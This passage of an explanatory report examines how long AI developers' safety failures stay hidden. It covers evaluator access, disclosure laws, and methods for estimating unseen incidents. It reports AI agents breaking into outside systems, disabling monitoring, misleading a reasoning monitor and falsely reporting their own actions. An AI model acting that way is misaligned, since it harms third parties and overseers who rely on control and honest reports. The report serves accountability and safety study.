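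METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI's summer pilot, which was separate from METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. The researchers worked under escort on computers that never left the building. They found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to escape their restrictions and act with a user's full permissions. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its live safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

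OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it removed. Some secrecy made sense because the full report described ways to bypass a working security system. But when evaluators can't say what a company has removed, readers can't tell whether a finding that seems mild was more serious before the cuts.

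Anthropic's arrangement with METR is more open. Six METR employees have company hardware and office space, and Anthropic can't veto their conclusions about risks, incidents or its own practices. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic had earlier sought much more control over publication but relaxed its demands during the talks. Anthropic has since described three levels of access, and only METR has the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, has the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

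An unredacted report can also be hard for readers to check. When METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI that automates research, Anthropic did not ask it to comment on specific redactions. But the section relied heavily on evidence the public could not see, including an internal survey of how staff used the models, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR had seen some of that evidence but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

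Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would give outsiders "employee-like access". The agreements it announced on 16 November with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study or test AI models, offer much less. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it without OpenAI's approval, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). None of the outside assessors get access to Slack, where staff talk to one another. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the assessments, and that assessors may ask to speak to other employees.

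Apollo did win useful terms. OpenAI can't remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Their work would therefore not cover a broken internal promise like the one about computing power.

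### Who reads the reports on internal use?

California's SB 53 covers models used only inside the company. Large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set and report to the office.

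The public can't read these summaries. The office must restrict them to staff with a specific need to know, and the law exempts them, like incident reports, from public-records requests. The office's anonymised totals will also leave them out. Even the officials who read them see only the company's summary of its own assessment, so they learn nothing about dangers the company did not assess.

The law also requires developers to report some incidents that harm nobody. For example, they must report a model that deceives them to get around controls, if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The developer makes the first judgement about whether an incident qualifies. If OpenAI sent the state a report about the model it paused, the public would not necessarily know.

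California's attorney general has had trouble getting information even with subpoenas. His complaint says that OpenAI answered them with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

In Europe, the AI Act's duties mainly concern models that a company places on the EU market. Under the July 2025 code of practice, a voluntary guide to meeting those duties, developers are expected to assess the most serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and report to the European Commission's AI Office. They are expected to publish a summary only if one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The code does less about models that a company never sells. The act's preamble suggests that the most capable models should always be subject to the relevant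 duties, even if a company uses them purely internally, but a preamble only guides interpretation and doesn't create duties by itself. Meta declined to sign the code in 2025.

### What happens when a company holds a model back

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was too powerful for public release because it had found thousands of unfixed flaws in common software. Anthropic gave a version to selected companies to help them strengthen their defences, according to Semafor's *Anthropic says Mythos model too powerful for release* (2026). OpenAI is now holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Both decisions may well have been right, since withholding a model prevents criminals from misusing it.

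A company that withholds a model on safety grounds avoids much of the scrutiny that a release would bring. It can go on using the model, perhaps to write the code for the model's successor, while ordinary customers never see how it behaves. If the company keeps the model entirely to itself, SB 53 doesn't require the risk summary that would have come with a release.

In an invented example, a model would have 100 safety failures if the company released it, and 60 of them would become public within two years. If the company keeps the model internal, fewer people use it and it has only 30 failures, of which three become public. Actual failures fall by 70% but publicly known failures fall by 95%, so withholding the model looks more effective than it was. The 30 failures may also be worse on average, because the model works as an agent among the company's own code and computers and may have fewer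 safeguards than a public version.

OpenAI accepts in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that internal risks grow as models become more capable. As a remedy, METR suggests assessing each company at regular intervals instead of each model when it goes on sale. Its early 2026 study worked this way and covered the strongest internal models whether or not the companies planned to release them.

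## How long do failures stay hidden?

Even a company that assesses its models every few months can learn of a safety failure long after it began, and the public usually learns later still. The exposure lag is the time from the start of a failure until the public learns of it. It consists of the discovery lag, which lasts until the company knows about the failure, and the disclosure lag, which lasts from then until the public knows, whoever breaks the news. Poor monitoring lengthens the discovery lag, while frightened staff and secretive managers lengthen the disclosure lag.

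### The lags in the known cases

Thirteen of the twenty failures in the table have enough dates to work out at least one part. Two newer accounts supply some of these dates. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives the days on which OpenAI discovered most of the six incidents it published in September 2026. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses nearly 100 pages of government emails and text messages to build a timeline of the Australian case. In the table, "None" means that managers made the decision themselves, and a dash means that the dates are missing or too vague.

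| Failure | Discovery lag | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit contracts | about 4 years | 13 months |
| OpenAI's missing computing power | none | 10 months |
| Intrusion into OpenAI's staff messages | 3 months at most | 15 months |
| OpenAI's shortened safety tests | none | — |
| Microsoft's image generator | — | 1 to 3 months |
| DeepSeek's open database | — | under a month |
| Google's missing documentation | none | about a month |
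| Meta's chatbot rules | none | — |
| xAI's tiny safety team | none | — |
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | 9 days | 1 day |
| OpenAI's agents on the German wiki | 2 to 3 months | some weeks |
| OpenAI's six published incidents | up to 7 months | 5 weeks to 4 months |
| OpenAI's agent in the Medicare portal | 8 weeks | 6 weeks |

The discovery lag is known for eleven cases. It ranges from zero to about four years, with a median of nine days. The median is low mainly because some of the failures were managers' own decisions, which they always know about. Among the six failures that a company had to discover, the median is between two and three months.

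The disclosure lag is known for ten cases. It ranges from one day to fifteen months, with a median of one to two months, and about half of the cases are close to that median. The three longest lags, all for OpenAI stories that insiders made public, were between ten and fifteen months, and the other seven were under four months. Eight of the thirteen rows are about OpenAI, so these numbers mostly describe one company. Only eight cases have both figures, and a single new case could move either median noticeably.

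Some figures also depend on when the company is considered to have known about the failure. For OpenAI's provision on departing employees' shares, the disclosure lag was five years if the company knew from the start, thirteen months if it knew once Sam Altman had signed the papers, and one month if it knew only when chief strategy officer Jason Kwon's team caught the provision. The total time from the provision's start to its disclosure was about five years in all three cases.

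### OpenAI's agents in 2026

The four best-documented agent incidents at OpenAI came out in different ways.

| Incident | Agents acted | OpenAI knew | Public knew | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (OpenAI's role: 21 July) | Hugging Face |
| German wiki | May and June | weeks before 4 September | 4 September | OpenAI, then outside researchers |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | by 12 August | 23 September | OpenAI |
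| US government sites | summer | — | 25 September | OpenAI and Transluce |

Hugging Face publicly disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Koch and his co-authors criticise OpenAI for speaking only after Hugging Face had, but by OpenAI's account it did not know it was responsible until 20 July. OpenAI's monitoring is a better target for criticism, since a large group of its agents attacked another company for three days and OpenAI took another week to realise it. The detailed reports by OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research were not published until 26 August.

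The takeover of DseWiki, a German site for programmers, lasted longer. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that agents left roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had taken about 20 edits in the previous decade. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*, a moderator began deleting pages in June, and the agents warned one another and created backup pages. About half of the usernames appeared to refer to OpenAI, but anybody can choose a username, so the moderator could see the posts without knowing who was responsible for them.

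Sydney Von Arx, who runs the nonprofit Nightingale, and researcher Cormac Slade Byrd discovered the activity in late August while looking for signs of unauthorised agents. They and two colleagues rebuilt the deleted pages from the edit history, and public server logs pointed to Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier. The company denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation, and said the wiki was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that attack.

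OpenAI acknowledged the episode on 5 September, the day after Reuters published its story. According to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026), the company said that its disclosure practices "need to expand" and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. It did not immediately answer when asked why it had waited.

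No standard clearly required OpenAI to disclose the wiki incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the European code of practice, which OpenAI signed, sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents fits neither category cleanly. But OpenAI had already described another misbehaving model voluntarily on 20 July, so it did not need a rule to do the same for the wiki.

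### Ninety-seven days in Australia

The Medicare case has the most complete timeline. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an experimental OpenAI model was researching government spending on medicines for skin conditions. It could not get the figures it needed, so it broke into a portal that publishes Medicare statistics. Services Australia, which runs the portal, did not notice. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack, and its security team had recorded it by 12 August.

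OpenAI wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the email about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard about it on 19 September, and he told reporters about it in New York on 23 September.

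The 97 days divide into about 55 when neither OpenAI nor the agency knew, 29 when only OpenAI knew, and 13 between an email that at first went unread and the news reaching the prime minister. The government was partly responsible for the last 13 days. Its officials first rated the incident "low" in impact, and on 18 September the agency's head of information security told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing "without mutual agreement". Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

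OpenAI said it delayed for 29 days because it wanted to finish investigating and then give agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). Its email of 10 September said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords and similar keys), and a briefing for the minister repeated this. On 29 September OpenAI said that the model had accessed credentials after all, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). OpenAI's reason for the delay has some merit, since an account sent in August would probably have been even less accurate.

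But the agency needed only a short warning, not a full account, to fix the flaw in its own server. The portal stayed online with the flaw for 34 days after OpenAI recorded the breach, and anyone else who found the flaw could have used it. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Altman earlier in September and says Altman did not mention the matter.

OpenAI has since dropped this argument. Kwon apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and said the company had learned that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said OpenAI would now notify affected organisations immediately and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025. The earliest of the six incidents that OpenAI published in September dates from October 2025,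 a month before the review period begins.

### Government websites in the United States

OpenAI's agents also used several US government sites in ways nobody intended. One read public census data with login details it had found online, and others posted public data from the SEC on an internet forum. OpenAI said on 25 September that its review had found this activity. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites* reports that the company had told the agencies "in recent weeks".

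The research lab Transluce, which had been investigating separately, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site, according to Boston 25 News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*. Transluce took its evidence to OpenAI and published its findings the same day as OpenAI's statement. The New York Times also reported the incidents, citing security researchers and an unnamed person. The table lists OpenAI as the source of this exposure, but the company may have been hurrying to keep up with Transluce and the Times.

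Altman said that OpenAI had not disclosed some incidents as quickly as it would have liked, and that it was handling them in order of severity. That order is sensible, but it leaves the company to decide which failures can wait, and OpenAI had classed the wiki takeover as less than a security incident. Koch and his co-authors cite a complaint that OpenAI refused to tell members of Congress about other incidents when they asked.

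### Do the new deadlines shorten the wait?

OpenAI once collected several cases of misbehaviour before publishing them. At least three of the six incidents it published on 16 September had been known inside the company for 114 days, since 25 May. Under its new procedure, OpenAI would have aimed to publish a case known on 25 May by about 10 June, even if it needed a minor investigation.

The first cases since then have come out much faster. On 3 October an OpenAI agent switched off a monitoring system's alerts because a researcher it was helping had told it not to send messages, and it took that to include alerts. On 6 October another agent removed monitoring from code it was moving, then falsely said it had not removed any live monitoring. According to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026), OpenAI noticed each incident on the day it happened and published both on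 20 October, within its target of twelve business days.

Neither case affected anyone outside the company, and cases that do will usually take longer to become public. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* reports that complex investigations, particularly those involving third parties, go on a separate track with no set timetable. According to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), OpenAI has said that the Hugging Face attack would have gone on that track. The Medicare breach probably would have as well. OpenAI also said on 20 October that it had confirmed several earlier cases in which work had started with monitoring disabled. Mynavi News gives no dates for them, so it is unknown how long they stayed hidden.

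The Indian Express article *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* notes that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot have also reported similar behaviour months after it happened.

### Why recent years look cleaner than they were

A list of known failures leaves out those that are still hidden, and recent failures have had less time to come out than old ones. This truncation makes recent years seem to have had fewer failures than they did. It also makes the delay before failures become public seem shorter than it is, because failures with long delays are still hidden.

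An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that 100 shortfalls begin in each of three years, spread evenly, and that none began earlier. The true exposure lags follow an exponential distribution with a mean of two years, which means that a hidden shortfall is always equally likely to come out in the next month, however long it has stayed hidden. A shortfall that began *a* years ago has then come out by today with probability 1 − e^(−a/2). Averaging this over all values of *a* from zero to three gives

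share known today = 1 − (2/3) × (1 − e^(−3/2)) ≈ 0.48

So 52% of the shortfalls are still hidden. The same averaging gives the mean lag of the known ones. A shortfall of age *a* contributes an average of 2 − (a + 2)e^(−a/2) years of observed lag, counting zero if it is still hidden. Averaged over the three years, this is about 0.37, and dividing by the known fraction, 0.48, gives 0.78 years. Someone who studied only the known cases would conclude that failures stay hidden for about nine months on average, when the true average is two years. No lag in the data can exceed three years, although 22% of the true lags do.

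| Year | Shortfalls that began | Of those, known today | Exposures during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 71 | 21 |
| 2 | 100 | 52 | 52 |
| 3 | 100 | 21 | 71 |

Developers' behavior does not change, but the known shortfalls fall from 71 to 21 when counted by the year they began and rise from 21 to 71 when counted by the year they came out. The first count makes developers seem much more careful over time, and the second makes them seem much more reckless. If developers then stopped failing altogether, about 60 old shortfalls would still come out in the fourth year, and newspapers would report many of them.

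The example is optimistic in assuming that every failure eventually becomes public. Some real failures never will, and waiting longer doesn't correct for those.

The real table has the same pattern. The five failures known to have begun before 2025 all took at least nine months to become public. The five known to have begun in 2026 all took about four months or less. Failures may now become public sooner, but a list that ends in December 2026 can't include a 2026 failure that will stay hidden for a year.

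A fairer comparison checks whether failures from each year became public within the same period. Two failures in the table are known to have begun in 2023, the broken computing pledge and the intrusion into staff messages, and neither was public four months later. Five that began in 2026 were public within four months. Truncation can't produce that difference, so something did change. The most likely explanation is that all five failures from 2026 involve agents in other people's systems, and that OpenAI and Anthropic began looking for traces of such agents after July.

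Private decisions, such as breaking a staffing promise or shortening a safety test, have often taken ten months or more to become public. The table has no such failures that began in 2026, but that is very weak evidence that managers behaved better that year. The table also omits the emails in which OpenAI employees warned about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack. Those emails did come out within months, but only after the attack had sent reporters looking for them.

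### Why some lags run to years

A contract can keep a failure hidden for as long as it lasts, and OpenAI's exit agreement lasted for life. Signers could not mention the agreement, so outsiders could not see that it had silenced anyone. The secrecy ends only when someone breaks such an agreement or the company gives it up. Google's version stayed out of the news for more than two years after OpenAI's became a scandal.

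Financial pressure to stay silent weakens slowly. Technology companies pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become theirs, in instalments, typically over four years. Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell unless the company arranges a sale. An OpenAI employee who saw something troubling in 2023 could therefore still have had a fortune in 2026 that depended on the company's goodwill. The pressure should ease once staff can sell on the open market, but OpenAI has delayed its stock-market listing, according to Financial Express. If employees have been staying quiet to protect their shares, some old failures may become public in the year or two after the company lists.

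Courts can force the release of information, but they rarely do so quickly. Ilya Sutskever's memo about Altman became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit about two years after he wrote it. California sued OpenAI four months after the Hugging Face attack. Any internal documents from that case may take as long to become public, and the court could seal them. Parliaments can be faster. The Australian minister responsible for Services Australia released the Medicare emails on 23 November, two months after the breach became public, because a senator had asked for them.

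Whether a failure has an outside victim matters at least as much. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in five days after it began. Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India without safety approval had no victim who could have known the approval was missing, and it took about nineteen months to become public. But a victim shortens the delay only if it notices the failure. Services Australia learned what had happened to it from the company responsible.

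### What a late exposure can still change

A delay of months matters because developers replace their models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, with GPT-5.6 Sol in between. A six-week disclosure lag fits within those seven months, but a fifteen-month lag is about twice as long. OpenAI had already released GPT-4 and GPT-4o when the public learned of the 2023 intrusion in July 2024.

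Even a short delay in disclosure can hide failures during a release. On the day the Astra rollout began, OpenAI knew about the wiki takeover, the Medicare breach and the six incidents it would publish on 16 September. The public learned of all of them within the next three weeks, but customers, journalists and officials had to judge the launch without information OpenAI already had. Earlier disclosure might not have changed anything, because the public already knew about Hugging Face, which was worse, and several of the incidents involved experimental models that OpenAI never sold.

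Late exposure is most useful when the practice is still going on. News of OpenAI's share provision came five years after the company wrote it, but still freed most of its former staff to speak. The wiki story led OpenAI to promise disclosure rules within two days and publish them within two weeks. The Medicare breach led the Australian government to set up a task force and strengthened its case for AI safety legislation in 2027. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

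Making a failure public can also help people who did not know they were affected. An organisation that reads how an agent got into someone else's server can check its own. Anthropic found its models' break-ins by searching its records after the Hugging Face incident.

A single decision is much harder to correct once circumstances have changed. By the time Fortune revealed that OpenAI had broken its pledge of computing power to the superalignment team, the company had already disbanded the team.

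## Can the unseen part be estimated?

Outsiders can count the failures that become public late, but not the ones that never do. Researchers who study fraud, wildlife and nuclear safety have the same problem, and they have found ways to estimate what they miss. These methods all compare separate sets of findings, whether from two groups of auditors, two lists or two inspectors.

### What new auditors found at Arthur Andersen's old clients

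After the Enron scandal broke in late 2001, the clients of its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had to find new auditors, who did not want to be blamed for old frauds. These clients were about a fifth of large US listed companies, and the closer scrutiny that followed exposed three times as much fraud at them as at other companies. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) used this episode to estimate how much fraud comes out in normal times.

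"How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?" compared 353 former clients of the auditor Arthur Andersen with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. It counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came out between then and the end of 2003. Nobody had foreseen Andersen's fall, so the extra scrutiny of its former clients could not have changed how much misconduct they had already committed.

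The calculation applies the identity that compares two developers' known failures to two groups of companies:

exposed fraud rate at other companies ÷ exposed fraud rate at Andersen's clients = (true rate at others × normal detection chance) ÷ (true rate at Andersen's clients × detection chance under scrutiny)

If both groups committed fraud equally often, the true fraud rates cancel. If the extra scrutiny also exposed every fraud at Andersen's clients, the detection chance under scrutiny is 1, and the right-hand side is the normal detection chance.

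Restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, are one example. The paper's figures imply about 51 restatements among the 353 Andersen clients (14.4%) and about 117 among the 2,404 others (4.9%). Dividing 4.9 by 14.4 gives 0.34, so about a third of such cases become public in normal times. The study repeated the calculation for three other measures of misconduct.

| Measure | Cases | Share detected in normal times |
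|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors brought to light | 21 | 29% |
| Restatements, leaving out clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Shareholder lawsuits over securities fraud | 63 | 47% |
| SEC enforcement releases | 59 | 52% |

The paper's best estimate is that 33% of fraud is detected, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. It pools the restatements with the frauds that auditors revealed, because new auditors were best placed to find both. On this estimate, there is about three times as much fraud as is detected, and about 10% of large listed companies commit securities fraud in an average year. According to the University of Toronto, earlier research had put the true rate between 10% and 18%.

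Andersen's clients may have been more dishonest than other companies. If they had committed fraud one and a half times as often, the detection chance would be 50%, not 33%. Comparisons for 1998 to 2000 on eight measures showed no sign of this. Dyck and his co-authors also reran the main comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny should have faded and the two groups should have looked alike. The groups did look alike on restatements and SEC releases. For shareholder lawsuits, the calculation gave 63% when it should have given 100%. That may be chance, since there were only 53 lawsuits, but the check is weak for this measure.

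Other objections suggest that the hidden part is larger. The new auditors probably didn't find all the fraud at Andersen's clients. If they found only 80% of it, the normal detection chance would be about 26%. About a quarter of the clients kept the same audit partner, who moved to the new firm with them. Scrutiny of every company also rose after Enron, so the comparison group was watched more closely than usual. Dyck and colleagues therefore present a third as the upper limit on the share of fraud that normally comes to light.

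The cases are also allegations, because companies settled them before any court ruled on intent, which fraud legally requires. The estimate has changed since an earlier draft, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2014), which put the detected share at a quarter and the share of large companies engaged in fraud at one in seven.

The method needs a burst of scrutiny that falls on some companies, for reasons unrelated to their own conduct, but not on similar ones. The Hugging Face attack doesn't qualify, because OpenAI drew attention for what its own agents had done, and that attention soon spread to the whole industry. Irregular, the contractor whose faulty hacking exercises exposed four developers, is a closer match for Andersen. But its known clients include most of the leading Western developers, and the rest, such as xAI and Mistral, differ from them in too many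 ways to serve as a comparison. There are also fewer than ten Western frontier developers, whereas Dyck and his co-authors had a sample of 2,757 companies.

Applying the one-third detection rate for corporate fraud to AI developers would be worse than having no estimate. Large US companies have compulsory audits, a regulator that investigates accounts, and lawyers who earn fees by finding fraud. AI safety has almost nothing equivalent, which suggests that fewer than a third of broken internal promises are detected. The rate could be higher for break-ins by AI agents, which leave traces on other people's servers.

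### Counting with two lists

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and catching some more. If a third of the second catch carries marks, the first catch was probably about a third of all the fish. The same reasoning works for two lists of failures:

estimated total = cases on list one × cases on list two ÷ cases on both

Suppose journalists have reported 20 safety failures and companies have disclosed 15, with 5 on both lists. Journalists found 5 of the companies' 15, so they seem to find about a third of all failures. If their 20 cases are a third of the total, there were about 60 failures. The public knows of 20 + 15 − 5 = 30, so about 30 more would be hidden.

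This works only if being on one list doesn't make a case more or less likely to be on the other. For at least one of the lists, all cases must also be about equally easy to find. Both lists must cover the same kind of failure in the same period, and whoever compares them must recognise when two entries describe the same event.

Some failures at AI developers are easier to find than others. In the invented example below, ten failures are famous because they involve a well-known company and a dramatic event, and 540 are obscure. The figures are averages, so some are fractions.

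| Kind of failure | Actual number | Found by journalists | Disclosed by companies | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4.8 |
| Obscure | 540 | 12 | 9 | 0.2 |
| All | 550 | 20 | 15 | 5 |

The totals are again 20, 15 and 5, so the formula still gives 60, but the true number is 550. Journalists and companies acted independently within each group, and the estimate is too low only because both lists favour the same famous cases. Applying the formula to each group separately would give the correct numbers, 10 famous cases and 540 obscure ones. But the expected overlap among obscure cases is only 0.2, so in practice an analyst would see no obscure case on both lists and would have to divide by zero.

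Real lists also draw on one another. The OECD's monitor has an entry on break-ins by Anthropic's models, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (OECD, 2026), dated 1 September, a day after Anthropic published a post about them. Anyone who treated the monitor and the company's disclosures as independent lists would find a large overlap and conclude that few failures were hidden. Companies also disclose failures because a reporter has called, as Google did with its breaches, and this too increases the overlap and lowers the estimate of hidden failures.

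The estimate can also be too high. A company that publishes only failures the press has missed would shrink the overlap. If the overlap fell from 5 cases to 1, the estimate would rise from 60 to 300. OpenAI chose the six incidents it published in September, so they are not a random sample. It cautioned that they were individual examples and not a measure of how often its models misbehave, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework*.

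The table of twenty failures can't supply the two lists either. It gives only one exposure route for each case, so no case would be on both lists and the formula would divide by zero. With better records, the method could give a minimum for the total number of failures if the lists clearly favoured the same cases. Two research teams could also search for failures without seeing each other's results, but their lists still wouldn't be independent because both teams would rely on the same newspapers.

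### Modelling failures and inspections together

Nuclear regulators, unlike AI researchers, have a record of what inspectors looked at as well as what they found. Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, used more than a thousand Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspections to study which plants broke the rules most often. His models allow for violations that inspectors missed and those that lasted from one inspection to the next. He named the general approach in *Detection Controlled Estimation* (Feinstein, 1990).

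These models have two linked parts. One estimates how likely a plant is to commit a violation, given features such as its age. The other estimates how likely an inspector is to notice a violation that exists, given features such as the inspector's experience. The data show only the product of the two probabilities. To separate them, the researcher needs a factor that affects whether inspectors notice violations but not whether plants commit them.

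Suppose experienced and new inspectors take turns at similar plants. Experienced inspectors report a violation on 30% of visits and new ones on 15%. Since the plants are similar, a new inspector must be half as likely to notice a violation. If experienced inspectors miss nothing, plants are in violation on 30% of visits. If they miss a quarter of violations, the true rate is 40%, and new inspectors catch 37.5% of violations. The comparison reliably shows how the inspectors differ, but the estimated total depends on how many violations the researcher assumes experienced inspectors miss.

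These estimates require records of inspections and investigations that found nothing, because there are no rates to compare without them. No regulator inspects AI developers on a regular schedule and publishes the results, and newspapers don't list the companies they investigated without finding a story. METR's early 2026 study of four developers came closest to an inspection, but it was a single round.

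A few published searches have begun to include negative results. On 31 August METR (2026) said that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. To use that result in a model, a researcher would also need to know how many runs METR scanned and how likely the scan was to detect a break-in. The data needed for a model like Feinstein's do not exist today, but one might become workable after some years if outside assessors visited several developers on the same schedule and recorded every check they made.

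### Anthropic searches its records

The nearest thing in AI to the Andersen experiment is the set of look-back reviews that several developers carried out after the Hugging Face attack. Each developer searched its own past records for incidents that nobody had noticed or reported at the time, closely examining records that had first received ordinary attention.

Anthropic began reviewing its old hacking tests two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the start of the review to 23 July. That day, staff saw signs that Claude models might have reached the internet and stopped all such tests. By the next day they had found three break-ins, the earliest from April. On 27 July the company notified Irregular, which had built the exercises, and contacted the three organisations.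 It published its account on 30 July.

The review covered 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Six of them, about one in 23,500, led to a break-in. In every run, the instructions wrongly stated that the model had no internet access.

Four of the six runs hit the same company, which had the same name as the fictional target. Claude Opus 4.7 took login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It realised that the system was real and carried on. According to Anthropic's later assessment, the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

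In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. The sixth run involved an unreleased research model, which scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped when it worked out that the company was real.

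The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything. Anthropic and Irregular also missed the problem for about three months, although the evidence was in the test records all along and took a day to find once someone looked. Anthropic said that real-time monitoring of the logs would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task. The first review missed the break-in because the AI agent searching the transcripts overlooked a set from runs with internet access. Anthropic's staff found these transcripts in August while gathering records for METR, which the company had asked to investigate.

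The fourth case moves the earliest known break-in three months earlier and raises the longest discovery lag from about three months to about seven. More importantly, it gives a rough measure of how well the first search worked. The company was looking hard, had full access to its own records and had publicly promised to report what it found, but it still missed one of the four known incidents. Preparing records for an outsider brought that incident to light.

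Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The review found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity". There may have been milder ones, but their number isn't stated.

The overlap formula is unreliable here because the July review and the wider search were far from independent. With the July review as list one and the wider search as list two, it gives 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4, which would mean that nothing is missing. The same company ran both searches on overlapping records, and both relied on AI, so a misleading transcript missed by one could easily be missed by the other. Something similar happened when Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning. They caught the other cases but missed the Mythos 5 break-in,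 because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the internet as simulated.

A developer's own records also can't show everything its models do elsewhere. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) treats Mythos 5's unauthorised actions in the UK government's tests as separate from Anthropic's four incidents.

Anthropic also changed its explanation of the break-ins. In July it called them closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' values and judgement. By September it had concluded that the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real, and it regretted making such strong claims about what they believed. A count of misaligned models would therefore have left these cases out until September, although a count of misconfigured tests would have included them from the start. METR is investigating all four incidents, but its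 November report on Anthropic covered the company's use of AI in its own research (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

### OpenAI's search is unfinished

OpenAI's own review will take several months. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, by late September it had notified dozens of outside organisations that its agents had got around their security controls or affected their systems in unwanted ways. Some agents had used exposed passwords, and others had bypassed paywalls.

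OpenAI also learned that its alerts could mislead its staff about how serious an incident was. On 20 September an agent in training reached a public chatbot through the system that translates web addresses. OpenAI's investigation found that other agents had used the same path, and that its monitoring had underrated the severity of some of those cases. Some had counted as failed attempts because the agent did not get the information it was looking for, even though requests had left the closed environment. A search that relies on the old severity ratings would miss these cases.

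Outsiders may also discover incidents through different evidence. Reuters reported in September that an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, had found that OpenAI's agents were scanning Hugging Face for weaknesses as early as 13 May, two months before the attack, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol'un hatalarını gizlemek için talimatlar yazdığını açıkladı*.

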